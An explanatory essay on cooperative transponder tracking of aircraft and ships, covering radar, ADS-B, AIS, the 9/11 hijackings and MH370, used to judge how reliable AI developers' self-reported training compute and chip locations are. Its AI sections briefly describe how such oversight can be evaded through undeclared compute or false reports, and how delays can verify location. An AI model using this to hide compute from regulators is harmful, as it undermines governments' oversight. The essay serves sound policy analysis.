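# Transponder tracking of aircraft and ships, and what its record suggests for self-reported AI compute and chip locations

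## Tracking that depends on the tracked party's own device

Governments that want to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need to know how much computing power developers use to train their models and where the chips are. Most of that information comes from the developers and chip owners themselves, so regulators need to know whether they can rely on it.

Aviation and shipping have relied on a similar arrangement for decades. Air traffic controllers, coastguards and port authorities track most aircraft and ships through onboard radio devices, which people on board can switch off or, in some cases, use to send false information. The long record of this tracking includes many cases in which another instrument was tracking the same aircraft or ship at the same time. That record gives a fair idea of how far self-reported figures can be trusted.

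Cooperative surveillance is tracking that depends on a signal from the tracked party's own device. For aircraft and ships, that device is a transponder, a radio that sends the craft's identity and other data, either continuously or in reply to a signal. Independent sensing works without the tracked party's help. Systems often combine the two, so for each one it helps to distinguish what the observer measures from what the craft reports.

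### Four systems

Primary radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo. *Aviation Safety* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the time the pulse takes to return gives the aircraft's distance, and the position of the rotating antenna when the echo arrives gives its direction. Neither measurement requires the pilot's cooperation. But the echo does not identify the aircraft, and the primary radars that controllers use do not measure its altitude.

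In secondary radar, a ground station sends an interrogation signal, and the aircraft's transponder automatically replies with an identity code and an altitude. The station measures the aircraft's position itself, using the timing of the reply and the direction of the antenna, but it relies on the aircraft for the identity and altitude. According to GAO, controllers get a new position at least every 12 seconds during cruise within radar coverage.

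With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), the aircraft also supplies its own position. Equipment on board works out where the aircraft is, usually from satellite navigation, and broadcasts the result about once a second, along with altitude, velocity and identity, according to CFI Notebook's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast*, a flight-training reference. The system is "dependent" because the ground station only receives what the aircraft sends, and a single broadcast shows only that a transmitter somewhere within radio range sent it. Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia were already moving from radar to ADS-B when GAO wrote in 2015, because a satellite-navigation fix is more accurate than a radar fix. Controllers gain that accuracy but no longer measure the position themselves.

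Ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which combines a VHF radio with a satellite-navigation receiver and other sensors on the ship, and broadcasts identity, position, course and speed. The crew types in some of the fields by hand. A group of European governments and shipping bodies examined those fields in a proposal to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The Maritime Safety Committee's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne AIS* (2026) reports that only 37% of 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam had entered the port's standard code as their destination. The rest used more than 30 other identifiers between them. The time zone was uncertain for every arrival time, and most ships gave their draught (how deep they sit in the water) without a unit.

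Those crews may all have been honest. But when most honest entries are irregular, a port can learn very little from an irregular entry, and a false one doesn't stand out.

| System | What the observer measures | What the craft reports |
|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | Distance and direction | Nothing |
| Secondary radar | Distance and direction | Identity and altitude |
| ADS-B | Only that a signal arrived | Identity, position, altitude, velocity |
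| AIS | Only that a signal arrived | Identity, position, course, speed, and whatever the crew types in |

### Why cooperation is cheap

If primary radar needs nobody's cooperation, why not use it for everything? Most of the answer is in how quickly an echo fades.

A radio signal spreads out over the surface of a growing sphere, and the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. Suppose a radar transmits with power P, its antenna concentrates the pulse by a factor G, and an aircraft is at distance R. The power crossing each square metre at the aircraft is P·G/(4πR²). The aircraft scatters some of this back, as though it had a reflecting area σ. The scattered part then spreads over a second sphere on its way home, which means dividing by 4πR² again. A receiving antenna of area A collects

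echo = P·G·σ·A / ((4π)²·R⁴)

A transponder's signal makes only one trip, starting at full strength from its own transmitter. If that transmitter has power P′ and radiates about equally in all directions, the same antenna collects

reply = P′·A / (4πR²)

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and a transponder's signal with the square. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the signal but only a sixteenth of the echo, so doubling a primary radar's range with otherwise identical equipment takes sixteen times the power. (Secondary radar also involves two trips, but the transponder sends a fresh signal on the second, so each leg follows the square law separately.) *Comparison of Surveillance Technologies* (Paydar, 2010), a presentation for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), lists ranges of up to 80 nautical miles for primary radars near airports and up to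 200 for those covering en-route traffic. Going from 80 to 200 nautical miles cuts an echo to about a thirty-ninth of its strength and a one-way signal to about a sixth.

The exponents don't capture the whole gap, because the echo is much weaker to begin with. Suppose an aircraft 100 kilometres away has a reflecting area of 100 square metres, and the radar antenna concentrates its pulse 2,500-fold. These are round, assumed values, but reasonable for an airliner. If the radar and the transponder transmit with equal power, the transponder's signal arrives about 500,000 times stronger than the echo.

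That difference affects both the cost of tracking and who pays for it. The owner of a primary radar has to buy a powerful transmitter and a large rotating antenna. Tracking transponders requires only a receiver, because the owners of the craft pay for the transmitters. AIS receivers are cheap enough that volunteers run most of the shore stations feeding the public ship-tracking websites. Satellites can also pick up AIS, although its designers intended it for ships some 10 to 20 nautical miles apart. A one-way signal is about 180 times weaker at a satellite 500 kilometres up than at 20 nautical miles, while a radar echo would be more than 30,000 times weaker. Researchers have used radar satellites to count fishing fleets, but such satellites need much more power than those that only receive signals.

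Cost affects both where aircraft are tracked and which signals controllers routinely watch. In 2015 GAO listed the oceans, the poles and parts of Africa, Asia and South America as areas with neither radar nor ADS-B. Pilots there reported their own positions by radio or satellite link, and on some routes up to 80 minutes could pass between reports. The 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) records that controllers at the large American en-route centres relied on transponder signals and usually did not display primary radar echoes, though they could call them up. An organisation can therefore have an independent sensor without routinely monitoring it.

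### What a delay proves

An observer can set an upper limit on a cooperative device's distance without relying on its owner's honesty. If the observer sends a signal and gets an answer after a time t, whatever answered is no farther away than c·t/2, where c is the speed of light. An answer after one millisecond puts the device within about 150 kilometres.

For a radar echo this is the distance itself, since reflection takes practically no time. For a device that has to process the signal before replying, it is an upper limit, because any extra delay makes the device look farther away than it is. Nothing can make the device look closer, provided that its reply depends on information in the signal that it could not have had beforehand. Secondary radar is slightly less rigorous, because the ground station subtracts a standard processing time to turn the limit into an exact position, and so relies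 on the transponder to keep to that standard.

A fast answer proves that a device is near, but a slow answer could come from either a distant device or a nearby one on a congested line.

### Who carries the devices, and what they get for it

Most of this equipment is compulsory, with some exemptions. In the United States, airliners must carry a transponder, and so, broadly, must any aircraft flying above 10,000 feet. Since 1 January 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also required ADS-B in airspace where it already required a transponder, according to *ADS-B requirement clarified for nonelectrical aircraft*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The requirement covers only transmitting, known as ADS-B Out. Receiving other aircraft's broadcasts is optional, and an aircraft that stays out of that airspace needs neither capability, according to the FAA's *Frequently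 Asked Questions*.

The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempts aircraft originally certified without an electrical system, including balloons and gliders, from carrying the equipment if they have not since been certified with one and they stay below certain heights and outside the controlled airspace around busier airports. Newer wording, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, refers to an "engine-driven" electrical system, which seems to extend the exemption to aircraft that carry only a battery. Anyone who has the equipment must keep it transmitting at all times, subject to exceptions such as the one the US Department of Transportation published in 2019 for sensitive government flights.

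The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages and on all passenger ships. National and regional rules cover smaller vessels. The European Union, for example, required fishing boats longer than 15 metres to fit AIS by May 2014. Owners of small craft can often choose whether to carry it.

The system works partly because of the law and partly because carrying a transponder protects its owner. Airliners have a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the crew if one comes too close. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In August 2006 a business jet and a glider collided at about 16,000 feet near Reno, Nevada, though everyone survived. The glider was exempt from the requirement to carry a transponder. It had one, but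 it was switched off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, recommended in 2008 that the FAA end the exemption for gliders, and in 2015 the FAA sought public comment on whether to do so.

Ships gain in the same way. An officer approaching a crowded port can use a neighbour's AIS data to decide whether to follow or overtake. The port can also plan its berths and pilots early enough for an arriving ship to slow down instead of waiting at anchor. The proposal to the Maritime Safety Committee gives some emphasis to this last benefit.

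Nearly all operators want to be seen on an ordinary day, so cooperative tracking covers ordinary traffic very well. But the craft it misses are not a random sample, because they include those whose operators had a reason to avoid being tracked. A high overall compliance rate therefore provides very little information about them.

### The lawful off switch

The aviation and shipping industries have both considered whether crews should be able to switch off the safety devices that track them, and both have kept the switch.

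The main argument for letting pilots switch off an aircraft's transponder is the risk of fire. Claims Journal's *FAA Says No Way to Thwart Pilot Sabotage* (2015) describes a letter in which the FAA rejected an NTSB recommendation to make flight recorders and other critical electronics impossible to disable in flight, because pilots must be able to cut power to a component that overheats. The FAA cited a 1998 Swissair flight whose crew detected smoke but could not cut power to the in-flight entertainment system. The fire spread and all 229 people aboard died. The letter dealt mainly with recorders, but the same reasoning applies to transponders.

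A few months earlier, Claims Journal (2015) had reported the NTSB's reply to this argument, which was that the newest aircraft already have many circuit breakers that pilots cannot reach. Rick Castaldo, a former FAA engineer, thought that more sophisticated breakers could guard against fire without giving the crew a switch. The FAA answered that a determined and competent crew member could still cut power to a broader circuit, whichever breakers the designers moved. That answer seems right, but it shows only that designers cannot make it impossible for the crew to cut power, not that making it harder would be worthless.

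In 2003, after the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the FAA proposed a rule, *Transponder Continuous Operation*, to make transponders harder to turn off during a hijacking. Each pilot would have had a single switch or button to set the transponder to 7500, the international code for a hijacking. After that, the transponder's control panel would have stopped working, and its power would have come through breakers that nobody could reach from the cockpit or cabin. Only ground staff could have reset the transponder. The FAA acknowledged that cutting all of the aircraft's electrical power would still silence it, and claimed only that nobody on board could do so "by reasonable means".

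The proposal described an incident that weakened its own case. An airliner with a similar system had taken off with the hijack code already active, because ground staff had set it by accident and nothing in the cockpit showed it. The airliner returned to the airport with two military fighters alongside.

Of the 146 comments the FAA received, 126 opposed the plan. The FAA had estimated that it would cost up to $88.1 million for 7,394 aircraft, while a survey by the airlines' trade association put the cost at $258.8 million. The international airline association feared accidental alarms and thought that a crew unable to switch the alarm off would be in even more danger. The FAA withdrew the plan in *Transponder Continuous Operation* (2007), mostly because it judged that stronger cockpit doors had made the plan unnecessary. Pilots kept the standby switch and the circuit breaker. They need the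 switch for routine work because controllers sometimes ask a crew to put a transponder on standby.

AIS broadcasts a ship's position to everyone within range, including pirates. Ships must keep it on at all times, but Marine Log quotes an IMO guideline that lets the master switch it off if he or she believes that its operation "might compromise the safety or security" of the ship. The master should then record the action and the reason in the logbook. EU and NATO naval forces gave masters the same discretion in their own advice on piracy.

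These are good reasons, but they mean that a craft can stop transmitting without breaking any rule, and the only record of why it stopped may be one its own crew wrote.

### Silence, false position, false identity

Cooperative tracking can fail because nothing arrives, because the position that arrives is wrong, or because the name is.

Silence is the most common problem and the hardest to interpret. People in shipping say a vessel has "gone dark" when it stops transmitting, and the term also fits craft that never carried a device. Silence has many ordinary causes. *Operation without a Transponder or with a Dysfunctional Transponder*, an aviation-safety reference, lists poor coverage, equipment faults, the restart of another system on the aircraft, crews who forget to turn the transponder on, and crews who misunderstand a controller. In *Do you know your ATC/TCAS panel*, an article for the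 aircraft maker Airbus, Vignault describes an A340 that had just left London Heathrow when a warning about its collision-avoidance system came on. The checklist told the crew to put that system on standby, but they mistakenly switched off the transponder as well, and the aircraft disappeared from the controllers' radar screen. For the first minute or so, the controllers would have had no way to tell from the screen that this was not a hijacking.

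Spoofing means causing a false position or identity to be reported. The tracked party may do this, or an outsider may interfere with the satellite-navigation signals the craft receives, so that an honest crew with working equipment broadcasts a false position. ADS-B and AIS are both vulnerable because they transmit whatever position the craft has calculated. Secondary radar is much less vulnerable because the ground station measures distance and direction itself, though it would still show a wrong altitude if the aircraft reported one. Several ground receivers can also locate a transmitter by comparing when its signal reached each of them, a technique called multilateration.

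False identity can affect every system except primary radar, which receives no identity and so cannot correct a false one either. Some cases are accidental, as when two aircraft share an electronic address because of an equipment fault or because a mechanic moved a transponder from one aircraft to another. Deliberate false identity is more of a problem at sea, and the IMO has started to respond. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) reports that member states agreed in May 2026 to allow a successor technology, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), as an alternative to AIS. The rules should take effect on 1 January 2028. VDES adds authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message.

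Signing position reports should make it harder for an outsider to impersonate a ship. It does less to stop a ship from signing a false position with its own key, and nothing to stop a ship from going silent. In those cases, someone has to look for the ship by other means.

### Training compute, and who vouches for the figure

AI regulators most often ask about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can calculate this from its own logs. An outsider might see the building or the power lines that feed it, but has no instrument that measures the total.

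A statement about compute or chip location by the developer or owner is a self-report, whether or not a law requires it. Some self-reports are voluntary, as when a developer chooses to publish a figure or a glider pilot switches on a transponder that no rule requires. Others are compulsory. A law requires the figure, typically above some threshold of training compute, but the developer still does the counting. ADS-B is the nearest equivalent, since the law requires an airliner to broadcast its position and the airliner itself supplies that position. A statement is independently checked only when someone else has compared it with their own measurement, as a controller can compare a broadcast position with a primary radar echo.

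Compulsory reporting should bring in more reports, and it lets a government punish any that are found to be false, but the reported numbers still come from the party being tracked.

The AI case looks weaker than the transponder case in two respects. First, certified equipment sends ADS-B positions automatically, second by second, whereas people calculate and write down a training-compute figure, which makes it more like the destination field that a ship's crew fills in. Second, a pilot who transmits an accurate position is less likely to be hit by another aircraft, but an accurate compute figure gives its developer no such immediate protection, so more of the motive for accuracy has to come from the law, reputation or the chance of being caught.

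Checking location is more promising, because the delay rule holds for a chip on a network as it does for an aircraft. But the rule only works on a chip that responds. Undeclared compute, meaning chips, data centres or training runs that nobody has reported, is like a ship without AIS, and checking the declared figures more carefully will not find it.

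## 11 September 2001: transponders off, radar still recording

On the morning of 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, just outside Washington. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field as its passengers fought to take it back. The attacks killed almost three thousand people.

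The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the aircraft and changed the code on the fourth. Controllers still had primary radar, which kept detecting the aircraft whose transponders were off. But American Airlines Flight 77 flew towards Washington for 36 minutes before anyone on the ground spotted it. The radar data was missing from controllers' screens for only about eight of those minutes.

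The fullest account is in the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* (2004), the opening chapter of the official inquiry's report.

### The four transponders

American 11 left Boston at 7:59 and stopped answering its controller at about 8:14. At 8:21 the hijackers turned off its transponder. Controllers at the FAA's Boston Center switched their screens to show primary echoes, found the aircraft and labelled it so they could keep following it, as Jones explains in *The First 109 Minutes* (2011), an Air Force history. They no longer had its altitude, so they had to ask other pilots to estimate it. Military radar operators could have measured the altitude, but most of the staff at Boston didn't know that.

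The controllers suspected that electrical trouble had caused the loss of the transponder signal. They did not think of a hijacking until just before 8:25, when a hijacker who was probably trying to address the passengers transmitted threats to the controllers by mistake. Boston's operations manager later doubted that his staff would have recognized the hijacking without hearing those threats.

United 175's transponder kept transmitting, but its code changed twice within a minute at about 8:47. The FAA's log, which the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general reprinted (Zinser, *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*, 2006), lists the codes as 1470, then 3020, then 3321. Controllers' computers use the code to attach a flight's name to its radar return. They did not match either new code to United 175, so its radar return no longer carried the flight's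 name.

The New York controller responsible for United 175 was also searching for American 11 and did not notice the change until 8:51. Two minutes later he asked colleagues whether they knew the aircraft on code 3321, and none of them did. Shortly after 9:01, other controllers in New York saw it descending through 9,500 feet but still could not identify it. It hit the South Tower at 9:03.

On United 93, the hijackers attacked at 9:28, and its transponder signal stopped at 9:41. By then controllers in Cleveland had heard screaming and a bomb threat over the radio, so they knew which aircraft was in trouble. They found it on primary radar, checked its position against sightings by other pilots, and followed it as it turned east and then south.

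### American 77, minute by minute

American 77 took off from Washington's Dulles airport at 8:20, bound for Los Angeles. Indianapolis Center took control at about 8:40, and the crew made their last routine radio call at 8:51. At 8:54 the aircraft began an unauthorised turn to the south. At 8:56 its transponder signal stopped, and it disappeared completely from the controller's screen.

The controller looked for a primary echo, first along the planned route and then to the southwest, where he had seen the aircraft start to turn, but found none. He called the aircraft and then the airline. Nobody had told him about the hijackings, and he concluded that American 77 had suffered a serious electrical or mechanical failure and was gone.

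When investigators reconstructed the data, they found that FAA radar had tracked the aircraft from the moment its transponder went off. But for 8 minutes and 13 seconds the system did not display the radar data at Indianapolis. The Commission attributed this to the way the software processed radar information and to poor primary radar coverage in the area.

The echo reappeared on Indianapolis's screens at 9:05, east of the aircraft's last known position. The hijackers had turned the plane around during the gap. The controller and two managers were still looking west and southwest, and the managers did not tell other controllers to switch on their primary displays. According to *6.1 FAA Awareness*, a longer account by the Commission's staff in the Rutgers Law Review, controllers had meanwhile been clearing other traffic from the planned route to the west. That was a sensible precaution for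 an aircraft in difficulty.

At 9:08 Indianapolis asked an Air Force search-and-rescue unit to look for a downed aircraft and asked the West Virginia police whether anyone had reported a crash. A minute later it told the FAA's regional office that it had lost contact with the aircraft, but the office did not tell headquarters until 9:24. By then the aircraft had been in the neighbouring centre's airspace for about a quarter of an hour.

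Indianapolis learned of the other hijackings only at about 9:20, and then began to doubt that American 77 had crashed. At 9:21 the FAA's national Command Center told controllers at Dulles to look for primary echoes. At 9:32 several of the controllers saw one moving east at high speed. They did not know what it was, but FAA staff warned the Secret Service, and controllers at Reagan National airport asked the pilot of an unarmed military cargo plane to find it. He identified it as a Boeing 757, tried to follow it, and then reported that it had crashed into the Pentagon, which it had hit just before 9:38.

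Other radar had picked up the aircraft before 9:32. According to *The Ghosts of 9-11*, a blog that examines the surviving radar files, military radar detected it again shortly before 9:10, as an echo without transponder data. The blog also notes that controllers at Dulles may have seen it as early as 9:25, though there is no evidence that they recognised the threat before 9:32.

So for most of the 36 minutes, the main difficulty was that people were looking in the wrong place or had stopped looking. But the missing eight minutes probably did disproportionate harm, because they hid the turn. A controller who had seen the echo turn east would have had little reason to search the west or ask the police about wreckage.

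### Searching for American 11

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation, was responsible for air defence. Its Northeast Air Defense Sector, in Rome, New York, covered the routes of all four flights and could call on four fighters, two in Massachusetts and two in Virginia.

Boston Center telephoned the sector at 8:37, nine minutes before American 11 hit the North Tower. This was the longest warning the military received for any of the flights. But Jones writes that the operators needed either an aircraft's transponder code or its coordinates to pick it out, and an unlabelled echo looked much like the thousands of others. "I don't know where I'm scrambling these guys to," said the officer directing the fighters. His colleagues were still searching their screens when they heard, after 8:50, that a plane had struck the World Trade Center.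 The fighters took off at 8:53.

Boston Center could follow American 11 on primary radar, but the Northeast Air Defense Sector could not find it. This was most likely because Boston's controllers were already watching the aircraft when its transponder went off, so they knew which echo to label. The sector started looking later and had to work out which echo was the right one.

The same difficulty may have helped a false report persist. New York's controllers saw American 11 disappear at 8:46, and some of them thought it might have landed at Kennedy airport. At 9:21 a military liaison at Boston, who had been listening to an FAA teleconference, told the sector that American 11 was still flying and was heading for Washington. The sector ordered fighters from Langley, Virginia, to get between it and the capital. A misunderstanding about their flight plan sent them out over the ocean instead,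 and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The Commission never found the source of the report. It was hard to refute by radar, because operators couldn't tell the unlabelled echoes apart and so could hardly show that one particular aircraft had stopped flying.

The search for the phantom American 11 did help the military learn that American 77 was missing too. A manager at the FAA's Washington Center mentioned it at 9:34, while sector staff were telephoning around for news of American 11. Nobody had told the military before then.

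Controllers also wrongly suspected that Delta 1989, another flight from Boston, had been hijacked. Its crew never switched off the transponder, the sector never lost track of it, and it landed safely in Cleveland.

Official accounts of the morning were wrong for more than two years. NORAD officials testified in 2003 that the FAA had reported American 77's hijacking at 9:24, which would have made the Langley launch a response to a real threat. An FAA executive had made the same mistake in an early chronology because he took the time from the sector's log without checking the aircraft's registration number, which was American 11's. Zinser found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly given false accounts of these notifications. The Commission corrected the record by comparing the accounts with tapes, logs and radar data.

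### The plan for a hijacking

Under the procedures in force that morning, a hijacked pilot would tell controllers by radio or set the transponder to code 7500. The report would then go up through the FAA to its headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort. The office of the Secretary of Defense had to approve the request. The fighters would fly about five miles behind the airliner and observe.

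The Commission found that the plan assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and "would not attempt to disappear", that there would be time for the approvals, and that the hijackers would not be planning suicide. Much past experience supported all three assumptions, and a hijacker who wanted to negotiate had to let the authorities find him. In 1993 a man hijacked a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt and forced its pilot to fly to New York. The pilot stayed at the controls, and the hijacker surrendered after landing. An officer involved recalled that it had taken more than six hours to get fighters behind the aircraft, which did no harm because everyone knew where it was.

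The plan's weakness was that it relied on the aircraft's own signals to reveal a hijacking. It called for every effort to get a hijacked aircraft to transmit 7500 so that NORAD could track it. When the signals stopped, controllers judged from ordinary experience that losing both radio and transponder meant a catastrophic failure or a crash. That inference was reasonable for most flights, and it led Indianapolis controllers to look for wreckage.

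### Four links in a backstop

An independent sensor is useful as a backstop only if it detects the aircraft, the system displays the detection to someone, that person identifies the echo as the aircraft in question, and someone with the power to act finds out in time.

| Flight | Detecting | Displaying | Identifying | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Worked | Worked after Boston's controllers changed their screens | Worked at Boston, failed at the air defence sector | Failed: fighters took off after the crash |
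| United 175 | Worked | Worked | Failed when the code changed | Failed: the sector heard as the aircraft hit |
| American 77 | Worked | Failed for 8 minutes 13 seconds | Failed: Dulles found an unknown aircraft | Failed: FAA headquarters never asked for military help |
| United 93 | Worked | Worked | Worked | Failed: the sector heard four minutes after the crash |

Safety investigators had already found that radar displays designed around transponders could leave controllers unaware of aircraft detected only by primary echoes. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Midair Collisions Prompt Recommendations For Improvement of ATC Radar Systems* (1999) reports that the NTSB recommended that year that radar systems track every aircraft without a transponder signal and display it conspicuously. The recommendation followed two fatal midair collisions, neither related to hijacking, in which controllers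 had failed to see such aircraft.

Controllers had identified United 93 and were following it, so better displays would not have helped. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34, and two minutes later Cleveland offered to call a nearby military base. The Command Center replied that more senior people had to make that decision. At 9:49 it asked headquarters whether to request fighters, and the person on the line answered that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters ever made the request, and the aircraft crashed at 10:03.

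It is also uncertain what fighters could have done. If someone had spotted American 77 when it reappeared at 9:05, the military might have had more than half an hour's warning. But permission to shoot down a hijacked airliner did not reach the sector until 10:31, according to the 9/11 Commission's earlier staff statement, *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. Even with the extra warning, fighter pilots might have reached the plane without being allowed to shoot it down.

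### What changed afterwards

Proposals for a transponder that nobody could switch off in flight appeared within days of the attacks, according to FlightGlobal's *Pilots may be reluctant to use emergency code says AEA*. By 1 October 2001, a team of industry experts had recommended that a task force examine several designs, including a hijack code that pilots could lock in, a panic button, and a separate transponder that a hijacker could not disable. Congress then authorised the FAA to develop such a system but did not require it to.

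The FAA's 2003 proposal was narrower than the early suggestions because the lock would have worked only after a pilot triggered the hijack code. None of the four crews entered that code on 11 September. Entering it takes five to ten seconds in normal conditions. The proposed single switch would have been quicker, but the pilot would still have needed a moment's warning.

When the FAA dropped the plan, it relied on the argument about stronger cockpit doors. The American pilots' union, one of the plan's few supporters, had already answered that argument in its comment to the FAA, saying that doors are meant to prevent a hijacking, while a locked transponder would help after prevention had failed. The union's point seems right, and the FAA's reasons for withdrawing the rule did not really address it.

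The FAA did change how controllers raise the alarm. It set up the Domestic Events Network, an always-open telephone line that NORAD, FAA facilities and the Department of Homeland Security all monitor. Controllers' facilities now had to report suspicious aircraft on it directly instead of going through layers of management. Zinser welcomed the change but found in 2006 that four of the five older procedures were still in force, and recommended removing any that conflicted.

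People who share radar data over the network still have to interpret it correctly. On 9 June 2004 an aircraft carrying the governor of Kentucky to former President Reagan's funeral approached Washington with a broken transponder. The FAA had allowed it into the controlled zone around the capital. The FAA then wrongly announced on the network that the transponder was working except for its altitude reading, and failed to recognise a radar return without transponder data as the governor's aircraft. The authorities evacuated the Capitol because of the flight.

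Afterwards the FAA required every aircraft entering the zone to have a working transponder that reported its altitude, and gave controllers more training. The new rule removed one innocent explanation for a missing signal, since an aircraft with a broken transponder was no longer allowed in the zone, but controllers could still learn no more from a radar echo alone than before.

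## Flight MH370: tracked by military radar and by satellite signals

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 00:42 local time on 8 March 2014. Its transponder signal stopped 39 minutes later, and nobody has yet found the main wreckage. The aircraft flew for about seven hours without a transponder signal, compared with 42 minutes for American 77 on 11 September 2001. Military radar tracked it for most of the first hour of that time. The main evidence for the other six hours is a handful of short satellite messages that were not designed for tracking aircraft.

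### From the last radio call to the last echo

The *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 is the official account of the flight. At 01:19 Kuala Lumpur's controllers told the crew to contact controllers in Ho Chi Minh City, and a pilot replied "Good night Malaysian Three Seven Zero". This was the last recorded radio call from the aircraft. At 01:21:13, just after the aircraft passed the waypoint IGARI, over the South China Sea, its symbol disappeared from Malaysian radar displays. Thai and Vietnamese stations lost its signal within seconds, so a fault at one ground station can't explain the loss.

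The transponder signal stopped during a handover, when each control centre could assume that the other was watching. Kuala Lumpur's controller didn't notice, because he thought the aircraft had left his radar coverage and would be talking to Vietnam. Under an agreement between the two countries, the Vietnamese controller had five minutes to start asking about the flight if the crew didn't call. He asked Kuala Lumpur at 01:39.

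Malaysian military radar showed that by then the aircraft had turned slightly right and then made a long left turn back towards the Malay Peninsula. It crossed the peninsula, passed 10 nautical miles south of Penang at 01:52 and flew northwest up the Malacca Strait. The radar lost it between 02:03 and 02:15, picked it up again, and lost it for good at 02:22.

These positions are reasonably accurate, but the heights are not. The data put the aircraft at 44,700 feet near Penang and at 4,800 feet less than ten minutes later. The investigators could not reproduce some of the recorded changes in a Boeing 777 simulator, and they relied only on the latitude and longitude.

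A civil primary radar near Kota Bharu, on the northeast coast, also detected what was almost certainly MH370. Its echoes appeared on Kuala Lumpur's display between 01:30 and 01:52 in four separate pieces, each with a new label that didn't name a flight. Investigators later found that the echoes matched the military track, but nothing in their chronology suggests that a controller connected them with the missing flight at the time.

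### A "friendly" aircraft

According to the Malaysian investigation team, the military recognised the echo as MH370 from the way it moved. The military did not send fighters because it judged the aircraft "friendly" and no threat to national airspace.

That was a sensible answer to whether Malaysia was under attack, but a friendly aircraft can still be in trouble, and civil controllers were looking for this one. Under their manual, they were to alert civil and military radar units if they believed an aircraft was lost or couldn't communicate. The investigators' list of the controllers' calls and messages up to 06:32 includes no exchange with the military. If the military was sure which aircraft it was tracking, a phone call could have moved the search to the correct side of the peninsula. Its certainty deserves some caution, though, because a radar echo's movement is fairly weak evidence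 of an aircraft's identity.

### A position that nobody had measured

The controllers did telephone the airline. Its operations staff gave them a series of positions, all of them wrong.

| Local time | Where military radar had the aircraft | What controllers heard |
|---|---|---|
| 01:39 | Crossing the Malay Peninsula towards Penang | Ho Chi Minh City: radar contact lost at BITOD, a waypoint farther along the planned route |
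| 02:04 | In the Malacca Strait, just after the radar lost it for 12 minutes | The airline: in Cambodian airspace |
| 02:34 | No echo since 02:22, when it was northwest of Penang | The airline: off the coast of Vietnam |

The position off Vietnam was more than 1,500 kilometres from the last military echo. The airline's staff had read that position from flight-following software, which showed where the aircraft was projected to be. They also said that MH370 was exchanging signals with the software, and controllers in Kuala Lumpur told those in Ho Chi Minh City that the aircraft was still sending position reports. The Vietnamese controllers had already objected that the planned route didn't enter Cambodia. At 03:30 the airline admitted that the positions were projections and no use for a search.

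The Vietnamese controller's report had a similar flaw. Neither his radar nor his ADS-B receiver had shown MH370 at BITOD, and he could not explain to the investigators why he had mentioned it.

The airline passed on its software's assumed positions as if they were observations, though nobody seems to have lied. This was more harmful than the loss of the transponder signal, because a missing signal gives people a reason to start looking, while the software kept producing plausible positions. If a controller had asked when the airline last received a position from the aircraft itself, the answer would probably have been 01:07, the time of the aircraft's only automatic position report.

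The false positions account for only part of the delay. Kuala Lumpur activated its rescue coordination centre only at 05:30, two hours after the airline's admission, and sent the formal distress message an hour later.

### Seven handshakes

The aircraft also carried a satellite terminal for telephone calls, data messages and the entertainment system. The British company Inmarsat relayed its signals through a satellite over the Indian Ocean to a ground station in Perth, Australia. If the station received nothing from an aircraft for an hour, it sent a query, and the terminal automatically sent a reply confirming that it was still connected. Investigators call this exchange a handshake, and they also use the word for a terminal's request to log on.

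MH370's terminal lost its connection to the network between 01:07 and 02:03. At 02:25, three minutes after the last radar echo, it sent a log-on request, most likely because its power had been restored. The investigators don't know why the power had failed. The terminal then responded to queries at 03:41, 04:41, 05:41, 06:41 and 08:11. The last gap was longer because an unanswered telephone call from the ground restarted the one-hour timer. The terminal sent another log-on request at 08:19 and did not respond to a query at 09:15.

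The request at 08:19 fits the time when the aircraft should have run out of fuel. Once both engines stopped, their generators would have stopped too, and a small auxiliary engine probably ran just long enough to restart the terminal.

None of these messages contained a position, but the ground station recorded the delay and frequency of each one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *MH370* (2014) explains how specialists from several countries used these measurements to define a search area. The station had started logging the delay at Inmarsat's suggestion after Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, in case the data helped to locate an aircraft.

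### Working out the last ring

Each measurement covers a signal's journey from Perth to the satellite, on to the aircraft, and back the same way. If T is the total travel time and c is the speed of light, then

distance from satellite to aircraft = c·T/2 − distance from satellite to Perth

The station logged how late each message was compared with an expected time, so the analysts had to add back a constant to get T. They calculated this constant, 495,679 microseconds, from 17 messages that the terminal sent before take-off, when the aircraft's exact position was known.

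The corrected delay for the 08:19 message was 18,400 microseconds, which makes T 514,079 microseconds, or just over half a second. Light travels about 154,117 kilometres in that time, and half of that is 77,058 kilometres. The satellite was 39,196 kilometres from Perth, according to the coordinates that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published. That leaves 37,862 kilometres between the satellite and the aircraft.

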